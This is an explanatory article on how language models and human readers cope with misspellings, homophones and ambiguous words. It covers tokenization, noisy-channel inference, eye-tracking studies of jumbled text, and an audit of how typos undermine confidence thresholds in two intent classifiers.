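# How language models handle spelling errors, homophones and ambiguous words, compared with human readers

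## Spelling errors, homophones and ambiguity, and how a language model reads text

Writers make typos, mix up words that sound alike, and use words with more than one meaning, but readers mostly understand them anyway. Programs that process text must handle the same problems. Text classifiers give each message one label from a list. Large language models learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions or follow instructions. Both can change their answer when the spelling or meaning of a single word changes, in places where a person would hardly notice. Some sentences, however, confuse people more often than they confuse models.

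A hypothetical city information service uses a classifier to send each incoming question to the banking, transport or weather desk.

| Version | Question | Right desk |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | How long is the wait at the bank? | Banking |
| Typo | How long is the wiat at the bank? | Banking |
| Homophone | How long is the weight at the bank? | Banking |
| Homonym | How long is the wait at the bank for the ferry? | Transport |

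A reader sorts all four correctly, perhaps pausing briefly at "wiat" and "weight". Each row poses a different problem for the classifier. "Wiat" may never have occurred in its training text, while "weight" occurred often, but in sentences about parcels and diets. The last row still contains every word that indicated the banking desk, all correctly spelled, but the mention of a ferry makes a different desk the right answer.

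A misspelling is any written form that departs from the standard spelling, whether by accident or on purpose. Sperduti and Moreo (2026) use the word in this broad sense in their survey of the field, *Misspellings in natural language processing*, and report that it has no agreed definition, with linguists tending to write about errors and computer scientists about noise. A typo is a misspelling caused by an accidental typing slip that replaces, inserts or drops a letter, or swaps it with its neighbour. "Wiat" for "wait" is a typo, but "nite" for "night" usually is not, because the writer meant to type those letters.

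A homophone is a word that sounds like another but differs in meaning. Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026), in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, give "wait" and "weight" as an example, and also the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river. The two banks share their spelling as well, and for such pairs there is the stricter term homonym: same spelling, same sound, unrelated meaning. A homograph has to share only the spelling, like "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb. (Strictly, homophones do not sound quite the same. Tseng and colleagues measured 14,000 spoken examples from American television news and found that pairs such as "wait" and "weight" differ in fine phonetic detail, partly in line with their meaning in context. None of that detail survives in writing.)

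Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning of a word the writer intended. The structure of a sentence can also be ambiguous. In a garden-path sentence, the opening suggests a reading that later words show to be wrong. "The old man the boats" seems at first to be about an old man, but "man" is the verb.

Misspellings, homophone errors and ambiguity pose different problems for the reader. A misspelling changes the form of a word, so the reader has to work out which word was intended. A homophone error puts a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, so only the rest of the sentence reveals the mistake. A homonym or a garden-path sentence contains no error but can be read in more than one way.

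### From letters to a label

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are usually whole words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. A tokenizer, a fixed procedure that runs before the model does, cuts the text into these tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of numbers, in its own table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a question about loans as in a question about ferries.

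Each layer of the model then recomputes every token's vector using the tokens around it, so after several layers the two uses of "bank" have different vectors. If a model separates the senses of a homonym, it does so in these layers. Tseng and colleagues used these context-dependent vectors to represent meaning. For each occurrence of a word, they extracted 768 numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using a window of five words that ended with that word. GPT-2 uses only the words to the left, so "ferry" cannot change the vector for "bank" when it comes after it, though later positions can still combine the two. Many classifiers use a bidirectional encoder, a stack of layers that mixes in context from both sides.

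The label comes last. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, describe a current classifier of this bidirectional type, Laya, which takes the list of possible labels as text along with the message. A small network turns the vector at each label's position into a score $z_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l/T)}$$

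The temperature $T$ controls how flat or sharp the distribution is. Suppose $T = 1$ and the clean question scores 4 for banking, 1 for transport and 0 for weather (invented numbers). The probabilities are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the typo changes the scores to 2, 1.8 and 0, banking is still the most likely label, but its probability falls to 0.512 and transport's rises to 0.419. A test that counts only correct labels would show no damage, even though a further drop of 0.3 in the banking score would send the question to the transport desk.

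A large language model doing the same job produces a probability for every possible next token, rather than for each label in a list. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The earlier steps are much the same, and the way the tokenizer handles a misspelled word affects the model similarly.

### How one letter breaks a token

Whether a word stays whole depends on how often it appears in the text used to build the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" then merges with "e". "Teh" is rare in edited text, and Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web pages full of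 "teh" is more likely to keep it as a single token than one built from carefully edited text.

*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a typo can change a word's tokens. "Assembly" is one token, but "asssembly", with an extra "s", is split into "ass", a word with an unrelated meaning, and "sembly", a fragment that almost never occurs by itself. Such fragments are left over from the merging procedure that builds the vocabulary. "Includ" was frequent during that process, but it was hardly used once "include" and "including" had their own tokens. In the six tokenizers that Sun and colleagues examined, these leftovers made up roughly 4% to 10% of the English vocabulary. A model has little chance to learn a good vector for a token that almost never appears in its training text.

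A misspelling can mislead a model even when it splits into common tokens. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token but "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg", so the model receives a very common pronoun that the writer didn't intend. A word can also be garbled in many ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) lists variants of "strawberry", including misspellings and versions split by a line break, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 distinct tokens to cover them. The model has to learn that all these sequences refer to the same fruit.

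Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 questions so that each contained one of the weak fragments, and gave them to two sizes of Qwen-3, an open model from Alibaba. The smaller model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100, fell by 1.78 points, and the larger model's fell by 0.98. When they removed the leftover fragments from the vocabulary, without retraining either model, the losses shrank to 0.82 and 0.29. So the fragments do some harm, but a recent language model can work out most of the words that its tokenizer splits badly, at least when the rest of the question is intact. Byte-level models, which receive the raw bytes of the text (roughly its letters), avoid this problem, but their inputs are longer.

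### Weighing the likely word against the likely error

How should anyone, person or program, decide what "wiat" stands for? The standard answer is noisy-channel inference, which treats the observed text as an intended message that has passed through a channel where errors happen. Araujo (2026), in *LipSpell*, credits its use in spelling correction to Church and Gale, who in 1991 ranked each candidate word $w$ for an observed misspelling $x$ by

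$$P(w \mid x) \propto P(w)\,P(x \mid w)$$

The left side is the probability that the writer meant $w$, given that $x$ is on the page. The prior, $P(w)$, is the probability of the word before looking at the letters. $P(x \mid w)$ is the probability that a person who means $w$ types $x$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities, we multiply $P(w)$ by $P(x \mid w)$ for every candidate and divide each product by the sum of all the products. Here is an example with invented numbers for "wiat" and three candidate words.

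| Candidate | Uses per million words | Typed as "wiat" per million uses | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 86.9% |
| what | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 13.0% |
| wit | 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.1% |

"What" is fifteen times as common as "wait", but "wait" is still the more likely correction because people swap neighbouring letters far more often than they type "i" for "h". Peter Norvig's well-known simple corrector, published in 2007, doesn't account for how common each kind of slip is. It collects the words within one or two edits of the misspelling and picks the most frequent, so among these three it would choose "what".

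The numbers so far don't include the effect of the surrounding words. In "Wiat time is it?", those words might make "what" 500 times as likely as "wait". The products are then 500 × 10 = 5,000 for "what" and 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 for "wait". "What" now gets 83% of the total, although "wait" was more likely without the context.

Correctors that work without that context fail on many errors, which suggests that a good deal depends on it. Araujo's LipSpell scores isolated words by spelling, keyboard distance, sound and frequency. It found the intended word for 77.3% of 1,000 errors by learners of English, against 72.8% for the widely used spell checker Aspell, but for only 32% of a collection of schoolchildren's misspellings. Errors by people who spell by ear are often further from the intended word than typing slips, which are usually a single edit away.

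Psychologists apply the same rule to whole sentences. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* describes a comprehender who weighs how plausible each possible intended sentence is against the chance that it would arrive in the form perceived. The literal reading of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" requires no error, but readers supply a missing "to". *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) explains that, in this kind of sentence, dropping a short word is a common error and giving things to people is a common event, so the plausibility of the corrected sentence outweighs the need to assume an error. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* extends the analysis to grammatical errors such as "The gift for the children are under the bed", which could have started as any of four correct sentences.

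The rule also explains why homophones and homonyms are harder to catch than typos. "Wiat" is not a word, so there must be an error, and both factors help to find it. But most people who type "weight" mean it, so the error term favours that reading even when the writer meant "wait", and the context has to be strong enough to outweigh it. A spell checker that looks only for unknown words will not flag the mistake. For the two meanings of "bank", the error term doesn't help because both are spelled the same, so the choice depends entirely on the prior, that is, on how well each meaning fits the sentence.

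### What the training text contributes

A neural model learns which words and which errors are likely from its training text, rather than storing either factor in a separate table. It learns first in pretraining, the largest stage, which uses a very large body of text, and then often in fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Models learn best what occurs often. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance falls non-linearly as the target knowledge becomes rarer, and that rare facts often take disproportionately more data to learn. Frequency is not the only factor, however. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. Among the rarest words, the models trained on the larger collection did better even on words that occurred equally often in both, probably because they had learned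 more about the surrounding language. These results concern rare facts and rare words, so extending them to misspellings is an inference, though a natural one. Raw web text contains many instances of "teh" where "the" belongs, but a set of tidy fine-tuning examples may contain none. Likewise, a corpus heavy in financial news contains few uses of "bank" to mean the side of a river. The direct remedy for misspellings is training with noise, which means adding misspelled copies of examples to the training data. It works best for the kinds of error that were added.

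### Errors by chance and errors by choice

Natural noise means the errors that people make in ordinary writing, or a simulation of them. Adversarial noise means errors that someone chooses because they change a model's answer. The same typo can be either, depending on how it got into the text. Brom and Weigang simulated natural noise by adding random keyboard slips to a fixed share of words, without considering the model. They created adversarial noise with a search that tried typos one at a time and kept whichever most reduced the probability of the model's original decision.

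The two procedures measure different things, and their results can differ greatly for the same model. If a message has 50 possible single typos and two of them change the label, a random typo will change it 4% of the time, while a search that tries all 50 will succeed 100% of the time. The first figure estimates what ordinary users will experience, and the second is what a patient spammer can achieve. Quoting the second figure as if it described everyday typing is a common way to make models look worse than they are.

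For the damage itself there are two usual measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and accuracy loss is accuracy on clean text minus accuracy on noisy text, in percentage points. Relative accuracy loss divides that difference by the clean accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen models, identical except for the tokenizer, on text with noise such as typos, spacing errors and faulty text scans. The average relative loss in accuracy was 15% in English and 21% in the four other languages they tested. They report relative loss because the models start from different levels. For example, a fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 60% to 51% are both 9 points, but the relative losses are 10% and 15%. The questions were simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and multiple-choice,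 which limits how large the loss can get. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, so a model that starts at 80% and is reduced to guessing shows a relative loss of about 69%.

Both measures can hide changes that cancel out. If noise turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed, so some researchers also count changed answers. Neither measure reflects effort, so a person who reads a damaged sentence more slowly but then answers correctly shows no loss.

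### From spelling correction to tests of language models

Research on misspellings began with correcting them. Sperduti and Moreo date the first dictionary-based methods to Blair in 1960 and Damerau in 1964. Araujo credits Damerau with finding that more than 80% of typing errors are a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap. For decades afterwards, most digital text was edited, and few people studied how misspellings affect other tasks. As late as 2007, Agarwal and colleagues found that misspellings did little harm to sorting documents by topic. Social networks brought in more unedited text from about 2010. In 2018, two papers, one by Belinkov and Bisk and one by Heigold and colleagues, showed that misspellings made neural systems markedly worse, especially at machine translation, which then dominated the research until 2022. With the arrival of large language models, researchers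 have since shifted from building remedies to testing how well models handle misspellings, partly because retraining such models is so expensive. Some of these models, especially commercial ones, already handle misspellings well. Sperduti and Moreo suspect that this is due to noisy web text in the models' training data, but the companies do not disclose enough for outsiders to check.

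## How people read jumbled and misspelled words

In the early 2000s, a paragraph of jumbled text spread across the internet. It cited Cambridge University research, which had never been done, as showing that letter order is unimportant for reading. This seemed convincing because most people could read the paragraph. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim about letter order experimentally in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*.

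Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The jumbled versions swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word (a noun, verb or other word with a meaning of its own) that had five or more letters, which was about 40% of all words.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Eye fixations per sentence | Fixations that went back |
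|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | solve the problem | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | slove the probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% |
| End of the word | sloev the problme | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% |
| Start of the word | oslve the rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% |

The internet claim was partly right. Swapping letters inside words slowed the students' reading by only about a ninth, but swapping letters at the start slowed it by more than a third. Rayner and colleagues add that fully jumbled text would slow readers more, because they left short words and function words intact.

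The reading rates also give a rough estimate of the delay from a single typo. At 255 words a minute, a word takes 235 milliseconds on average, and at 227 it takes 264. If the extra time fell entirely on the 40% of words with a swap, each swap inside a word added about 73 milliseconds, and each swap at the start about 330. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019), in *Reading without spaces*, measured the delay on individual words directly. French readers looked at a word with two inner consonants swapped for 67 milliseconds longer than at the same word spelled correctly. The close match is partly coincidence, since the languages and the words were different. Without spaces between words, the delay from a swap rose to 83 milliseconds, so the same error slows readers more when they have fewer other cues.

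The Durham students answered comprehension questions after 30% of the sentences, with high accuracy, but half of them reported not understanding a few words. A reader can often answer a question about a sentence without recognising every word in it, so correct answers may conceal some difficulty in reading.

### Replaced letters cost far more

Replacing letters slowed readers more than swapping them, which leaves all of a word's letters on the page. Rayner and colleagues compared the results of their 2006 experiment on swaps with those of a 1975 experiment in which Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters. In the 1975 experiment, similar-looking replacements doubled reading time when they were inside the word ("pncblem") or at its end ("problnc"), and raised it to 2.5 times normal at the start ("qroblem"). Differently shaped letters tripled reading time inside the word ("prkylem") or at the end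 ("problky"), and quadrupled it at the start ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered in every condition except similar-looking letters inside the word. Even the worst swaps in the 2006 experiment raised reading time to only about 1.6 times normal. The gap is large, though its size is only approximate because the experiments were three decades apart.

Context alone cannot explain why "rpoblem" is easier to read than "fyoblem". In "The boy could not solve the problem", the last word is equally predictable with either misspelling, so readers who relied only on the rest of the sentence would find both about equally hard. In terms of noisy-channel inference, the prior is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how well the letters on the page indicate the intended word. Replacing letters throughout a text also weakens the context, because the neighbouring words are damaged too.

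### Why the first letter matters most

Some theories of word recognition explain why swapped letters are so much easier to undo than replaced ones. They propose that readers register which letters come before which others, rather than each letter's exact position. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, illustrate this with "farm", which contains the ordered pairs FA, FR, FM, AR, AM and RM. The jumbled form "fram" keeps all of these pairs except AR. Replacing the same two letters to give "folm" leaves only FM.

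But counting pairs doesn't explain the effect of position, since "afrm" also keeps five of the six. Part of the explanation is visual. Neighbouring letters make a letter harder to identify, and an inner letter has neighbours on both sides, while the first and last letters each have a space on one side. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this idea by Johnson and Eisler, who filled the spaces between words with # signs. The last letter then lost its advantage over the inner letters, but the first letter didn't. So the first letter seems to matter for another reason too, perhaps because it narrows down the possible words.

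Word structure also affects how hard a jumbled word is to read. Rayner and colleagues cite earlier work in which "susnhine" was harder to read than "sunhsine", because the swap in "susnhine" crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine". Two typos can therefore involve the same number of edits but differ in how hard they are to read.

### Age and reading skill

Most of this evidence comes from students, but Warrington and colleagues repeated the jumbled-sentence test with 20 young adults and 20 adults aged 65 or over. Accuracy on the comprehension questions averaged 94% and did not differ by age or type of text. Participants then reread the sentences and circled any words they couldn't understand, and 31 of the 40 circled none of the jumbled ones. Swapping letters at the start of words slowed the older readers more than the younger ones, by about half a second per sentence, the researchers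 estimated. In a second experiment, the screen corrected each jumbled word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it, and the age difference disappeared. The older readers had evidently spent the extra time on going back to check words rather than on recognising them at first sight.

Other differences among skilled adult readers seem to be small. Lee and colleagues tested 100 students and staff at the University of Southampton, using a screen that changed a word when the reader's eyes reached it. Until then, the word to the right of the reader's gaze might be "monkey", "mnokey" or "mrekey". The preview with swapped letters disrupted reading less than the one with replaced letters, and this advantage hardly varied with readers' scores on tests that included spelling, vocabulary and working memory. But none of the participants had known reading difficulties and their average age was about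 20, so the study provides little evidence about weaker readers.

Children differ more in how they handle jumbled words. According to Lee and colleagues' review of earlier studies, swapping the second and third letters disrupted reading less in children with stronger reading skills. In a study of Catalan children, better readers were also less likely to mistake "mohter" for a real word. The same skill can help with both because recovering "mother" from "mohter" and noticing that the spelling is wrong are different tasks. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues found in *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed-Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading* that children with dyslexia are less sensitive to a swap of the first two letters in the word they are about to read. They attribute this to less precise knowledge of how words are spelled.

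### Repairing whole sentences

Readers repair missing and extra words as well as damaged ones. In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (2013), Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested whether these repairs follow the predictions of noisy-channel inference. They gave people correctly spelled sentences with absurd literal meanings, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and asked a question about each. For this sentence, they asked whether the daughter received something. Readers who supply the missing "to" answer yes, while those who take the sentence literally answer no.

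Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the results. The percentages below are averages over all the sentences of each type.

| Example | Error a reader would have to assume | Literal readings |
|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | One missing word | 46.0% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | One extra word | 66.1% |
| The ball kicked the girl. | Two edits | 93.4% |

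Readers usually accepted an absurd meaning when the sensible one was two edits away. They also assumed a missing word more readily than an extra one, which fits how likely each error is. "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" has only eight words, so a writer who drops one at random is fairly likely to drop "to". A writer who adds a word at random could add any word in the language, in any position, and is much less likely to add "to" in that exact place.

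Gibson and colleagues also varied the other sentences in the experiment. When half of the 60 filler sentences contained errors, such as a missing function word or two words in the wrong order, literal readings of the one-edit sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. When they instead raised the share of absurd sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, literal readings rose to 72.6%. Both results are as expected, since readers who see many errors should be quicker to assume another, and readers who see many absurd sentences should conclude that the writer sometimes means absurd things. However, the experiments with more absurd sentences were also longer and had different participants, which weakens that comparison. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both differences and still found more literal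 readings among people who had seen more absurd sentences.

People also adapt to the types of error they encounter. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a 2018 experiment in which Ryskin and others asked readers to correct sentences. Readers who had already seen phrases with swapped words, such as "in the time of nick", were more likely to change "the oven cleaned the grandmother" to "the grandmother cleaned the oven". A person can thus learn what errors to expect within one sitting, while a classifier trained with noise has to learn this before anyone uses it.

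In *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a pattern among Mandarin speakers much like the one in English. They also discuss a complication that Poppels and Levy found in 2016. Readers often repair "The package fell from the floor to the table", although restoring the sensible meaning by deleting and inserting words would take four edits. Readers must therefore also consider that two words may have been swapped.

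German is useful for testing which words readers mentally exchange, because its articles mark who does what to whom. In *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, Bader and Meng (2025) ran five experiments with sentences such as "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen", literally "the bone has eaten the dachshund". Exchanging "den" and "der" restores both the sensible meaning and the usual German word order, and participants often answered as if they had made that repair. They rarely did so when the absurd sentence already had the usual order ("Der Knochen hat den Dackel gegessen"). Yet participants frequently exchanged the nouns when asked outright to correct absurd sentences, so how repairable a sentence seems can depend on the task.

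Researchers also disagree about what the yes-no answers measure. Some, including Bader and Meng in earlier work, argue that readers first understand the literal meaning correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question. Brain recordings help because they do not depend on an answer. Gibson reports an experiment in which 24 people read "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing..." with various endings. The ending "antidote", an easy slip for "anecdote", produced a late electrical response called the P600, about 600 milliseconds after the word. "Hearse", which resembles no sensible ending, produced only an earlier response typical of unexpected words. Researchers have traditionally linked the P600 to grammatical problems, but "an amusing antidote" is grammatical. Gibson proposes that the P600 occurs when the reader can find a correction. The sample was small, but the result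 suggests that people start to repair a wrong word while they are still reading.

### When a repair hides the error

The same habit can make people accept nonsense. "More students have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but it compares a number of students with nothing. Linguists call this a comparative illusion. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, collected acceptability ratings from 494 people. Participants rated such sentences as highly as proper ones like "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", and far above other kinds of nonsense.

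According to noisy-channel theory, the sentence sounds acceptable because it is close to sentences people do say. In an earlier study, participants most often took it to mean that students had been to Russia more often than the speaker had, which requires only moving "more". The theory predicts that sentences should sound better when their repairs are more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using language models and people's judgements to estimate the probability of the possible intended sentences and of the errors that would turn them into the illusion. The resulting scores predicted how acceptable people found the different versions, even after the researchers allowed for other influences, such as how probable the sentence itself was. The scores also explained why "than I have" creates a stronger illusion than "than the teacher has".

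These results don't establish how readers process such sentences. A rival account holds that people process them too shallowly to notice the problem. Zhang and colleagues think the two accounts may be compatible, since noisy-channel theory describes which interpretation people should reach and shallow processing describes one way they might reach it. On either account, human readers are a poor standard for detecting this kind of error, even though they are good at understanding text with typos.

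### Matching the conditions for people and models

People can slow down and reread words with swapped letters, so their reading speed drops before their comprehension does. An ordinary classifier can't trade time for accuracy in this way. It passes every message through the same layers once before producing a label, so "wiat" gets almost no more computation than "wait", apart from perhaps an extra token or two. A language model that reasons at length before it answers can use more computation on a difficult word, which is closer to rereading.

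A fair comparison should therefore report how long the people took and whether the model could reason before answering. The amount of damage to the text has to match too. About two in five words that the Durham students read had swapped letters, so their results are a poor guide to how people handle a message with a single typo, where the delay may be under a tenth of a second. Instructions can also make a difference. Warrington and colleagues told participants beforehand that some letters might be mixed up and that they would probably be able to guess most of the words. A classifier normally gets no such warning, although a language model's prompt can include one.

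## An intent classifier whose decisions change with one typo

Brom and Weigang's audit of Laya includes a test much like the Durham reading experiment. The sentences are short requests to a voice assistant, and a program has to choose what the user wants, which researchers call the intent, from a list. For "Set an alarm for 7am", the intent is to set an alarm. An assistant that picks a different intent will do the wrong thing even if it does everything else correctly.

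The test covers two current models. Laya, the bidirectional classifier described earlier, has open weights, so anyone can download it and train it further. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, runs only on TypeSafe's servers, and the company has not published the model's architecture, size or training data. Both models take the list of options as text and return a probability for each option.

### The requests and the simulated typos

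The requests come from a dataset that FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues presented in *MASSIVE* (2022). Professional translators turned English voice-assistant requests, covering 60 intents, into 50 other languages. Brom and Weigang used the same 2,000 requests in Portuguese and English. They gave five options for each request, the right intent and four others drawn at random, so blind guessing scores 20%.

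Five options make the task fairly easy. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) gave 41 open-weight language models the full list of 60 intents, with no training examples. The models' average accuracy on MASSIVE was 43%. For 21 of the 41, the most common mistake was confusing a request to play music with a question about music. Four wrong options drawn at random will seldom include one so similar to the right answer. When Brom and Weigang drew the wrong options mainly from the same topic as the right one, Jev lost about 4 points on clean text and the fine-tuned Laya about 5. They did not test this harder version with typos, so the effect of typos there is unknown.

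They simulated typing errors in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, dropping a letter, doubling one or swapping two. A "mixed" version also swapped neighbouring words and removed accents, capitals and punctuation. The damage is light, because English requests in MASSIVE average about seven words. If each word has a one-in-ten chance of a typo, nearly half of the requests ($0.9^7 \approx 48\%$) contain no typos. The test is also slightly artificial, since people speak to voice assistants, and a speech recogniser that mishears them produces wrong words rather than typos.

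### Accuracy with and without noise

Brom and Weigang tested Laya as its developer released it and after fine-tuning on 11,274 clean Portuguese requests from MASSIVE. The percentages below are for the 1,000 requests per language they set aside for reporting results.

| Model | Language | Clean | Typos, 10% of words | Mixed noise, 10% | Mixed noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.4% |
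| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% |

With typos in 10% of the words, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy on Portuguese falls from 97.3% to 94.4%. This 2.9-point drop doubles the number of errors, from 27 to 56 per thousand requests. If about half of the requests contain no typo, accuracy on the other half falls by about 5 or 6 points.

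Noise also changes which model looks better. On clean Portuguese, the fine-tuned Laya beats Jev by 2.3 points, but its lead is only half a point when 10% of the words have typos. Under the heaviest mixed noise in English, Laya is 2.7 points behind. Ganesh and colleagues similarly found that Mistral-7B-Instruct had the best average accuracy across their eight datasets, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typos, though they tried only one random set.

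Swapping neighbouring words, by contrast, had almost no effect on any of the models in Brom and Weigang's test. A short request often has one or two words that indicate the intent, and swapping leaves those words intact, while a typo can change the spelling of one of them.

### Acting only above a threshold

Operators usually accept a model's answer when the model is confident and escalate when it is unsure, as summarized in the subtitle of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). The operator sets a threshold $\tau$. If $C$, the probability of the model's top option, is at least $\tau$, the software acts on that option. Otherwise, the request goes to a person or a stronger model.

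The arrangement depends on calibration, which means that the probabilities match how often the answers are right. TypeSafe trains Jev with the aim that answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, and developers can use their own data to decide where human review should start. If a model is calibrated, the costs alone determine the best threshold. Suppose a wrong action costs $C_e$ and a review costs $C_r$. Acting on an answer with probability $c$ has an expected cost of $(1-c)\,C_e$, which is less than the cost of a review when

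$$c > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

So if a wrong action is ten times as costly as a review, the software should act above 0.9.

Many operators want to promise something simpler, for example that 95% of the automatic decisions will be right:

$$\theta(\tau) = P(\text{right} \mid C \ge \tau) \ge 0.95$$

They have to estimate $\theta(\tau)$ from a sample of requests with known answers. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which accuracy in the sample reaches 95%. But when the target was hard to meet, Brom and Weigang found that the true accuracy fell short of it in 39% to 53% of trials, even though the sample and the later requests were of the same kind. For the noise test they therefore used a more cautious rule, which accepts a threshold only if, given the sample, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy exceeds the target.

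Typos can break the promise even so. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 requests and a threshold chosen on clean text.

| | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 100 | 120 |
| Decided automatically | 900 | 880 |
| Right | 873 | 828 |
| Wrong | 27 | 52 |
| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 97.0% | 94.1% |

The clean requests satisfy the cautious rule, since its lower estimate of the accuracy is about 95.9%. The typos affect 45 requests that the model had got right. In 20 of them, the confidence drops below the threshold, so they go to a person and do no harm. In the other 25, the model picks a wrong intent and its confidence stays above the threshold. Those 25 errors are enough to break the promise, which had a margin of only 2 points. Brom and Weigang call this margin the slack.

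The fine-tuned Laya is a more extreme case. It is right on more than 95% of clean Portuguese requests even if it decides all of them, so the rule set a threshold that let it decide 999 of every 1,000, leaving almost none for a person to check. When typos lowered its overall accuracy to 94.4%, it could no longer meet the promised 95%.

### How often the promise broke

Brom and Weigang drew 1,000 samples of clean requests, chose a threshold on each, and tested it on clean and noisy versions of the reporting half. On clean text, Jev and the fine-tuned Laya met the 95% target with every threshold. The twelve noisy conditions covered typos and mixed noise, each at three strengths in two languages. The fine-tuned Laya missed the target in eleven of them, with 95% to 100% of its thresholds failing in each. Jev missed it in nine, with 13% to 81% failing.

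Under mixed noise at 10%, Jev's guarantee failed with 75% of the thresholds in English but only 15% in Portuguese, even though Jev was slightly less accurate in Portuguese. This is probably because its accuracy on clean Portuguese was already close to 95%, so the rule produced stricter thresholds, which left more margin when noise was added.

A separate test on the other language versions of MASSIVE supports the arithmetic. With a threshold chosen in English, Jev had a slack of 1.2 points. The guarantee held in every language where Jev lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy and failed in every language where it lost 1.2 or more. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, which was indistinguishable from chance, yet a 90% guarantee set on clean headlines then failed in half of the trials. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss such failures.

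### The worst single typo

The typos described so far were random. Brom and Weigang also measured Laya's worst case, using 200 requests per language and typos chosen to change its decision.

| Share of Portuguese decisions changed | One typo | Two typos | Three typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, as released | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 27.5% | 59% | 77.5% |

The English results were similar, and Jev did not take part. With 200 requests, the true figure behind the 27.5% could be anywhere from 21% to 34%. The 27.5% is also several times the damage from ordinary typos, as one would expect of adversarial noise.

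Among the decisions that a typo changed, the median probability before the typo was 0.9999. In Portuguese, 88% of them had started at 0.99 or more. High confidence is normal for this model. On the clean Portuguese requests, 896 of its 1,000 answers had a confidence of at least 0.97, and only eight of those 896 were wrong. Confidence therefore doesn't help identify the decisions that a typo could change, because it was about as high for them as for the rest.

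### Why confidence gives no warning

At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula given earlier implies that an option with a probability of 0.9999 scores at least 9.2 higher than the next option. That lead is large, but it applies only to one particular sequence of tokens. A typo changes the sequence, and the size of the original lead does not indicate how much of it would remain.

Two of Brom and Weigang's Portuguese examples show this. One request asks for the time difference between California and New York, and the fine-tuned Laya chose time conversion with a probability of 0.997. Deleting the word "horária" (the "time" in "time difference") removed almost all of that probability. Another request asks for notifications about calendar events. The model chose the calendar intent with a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any one word didn't change the decision, because several words supported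 it. Although the two probabilities are nearly the same, a typo in the wrong place is much more likely to change the first decision than the second.

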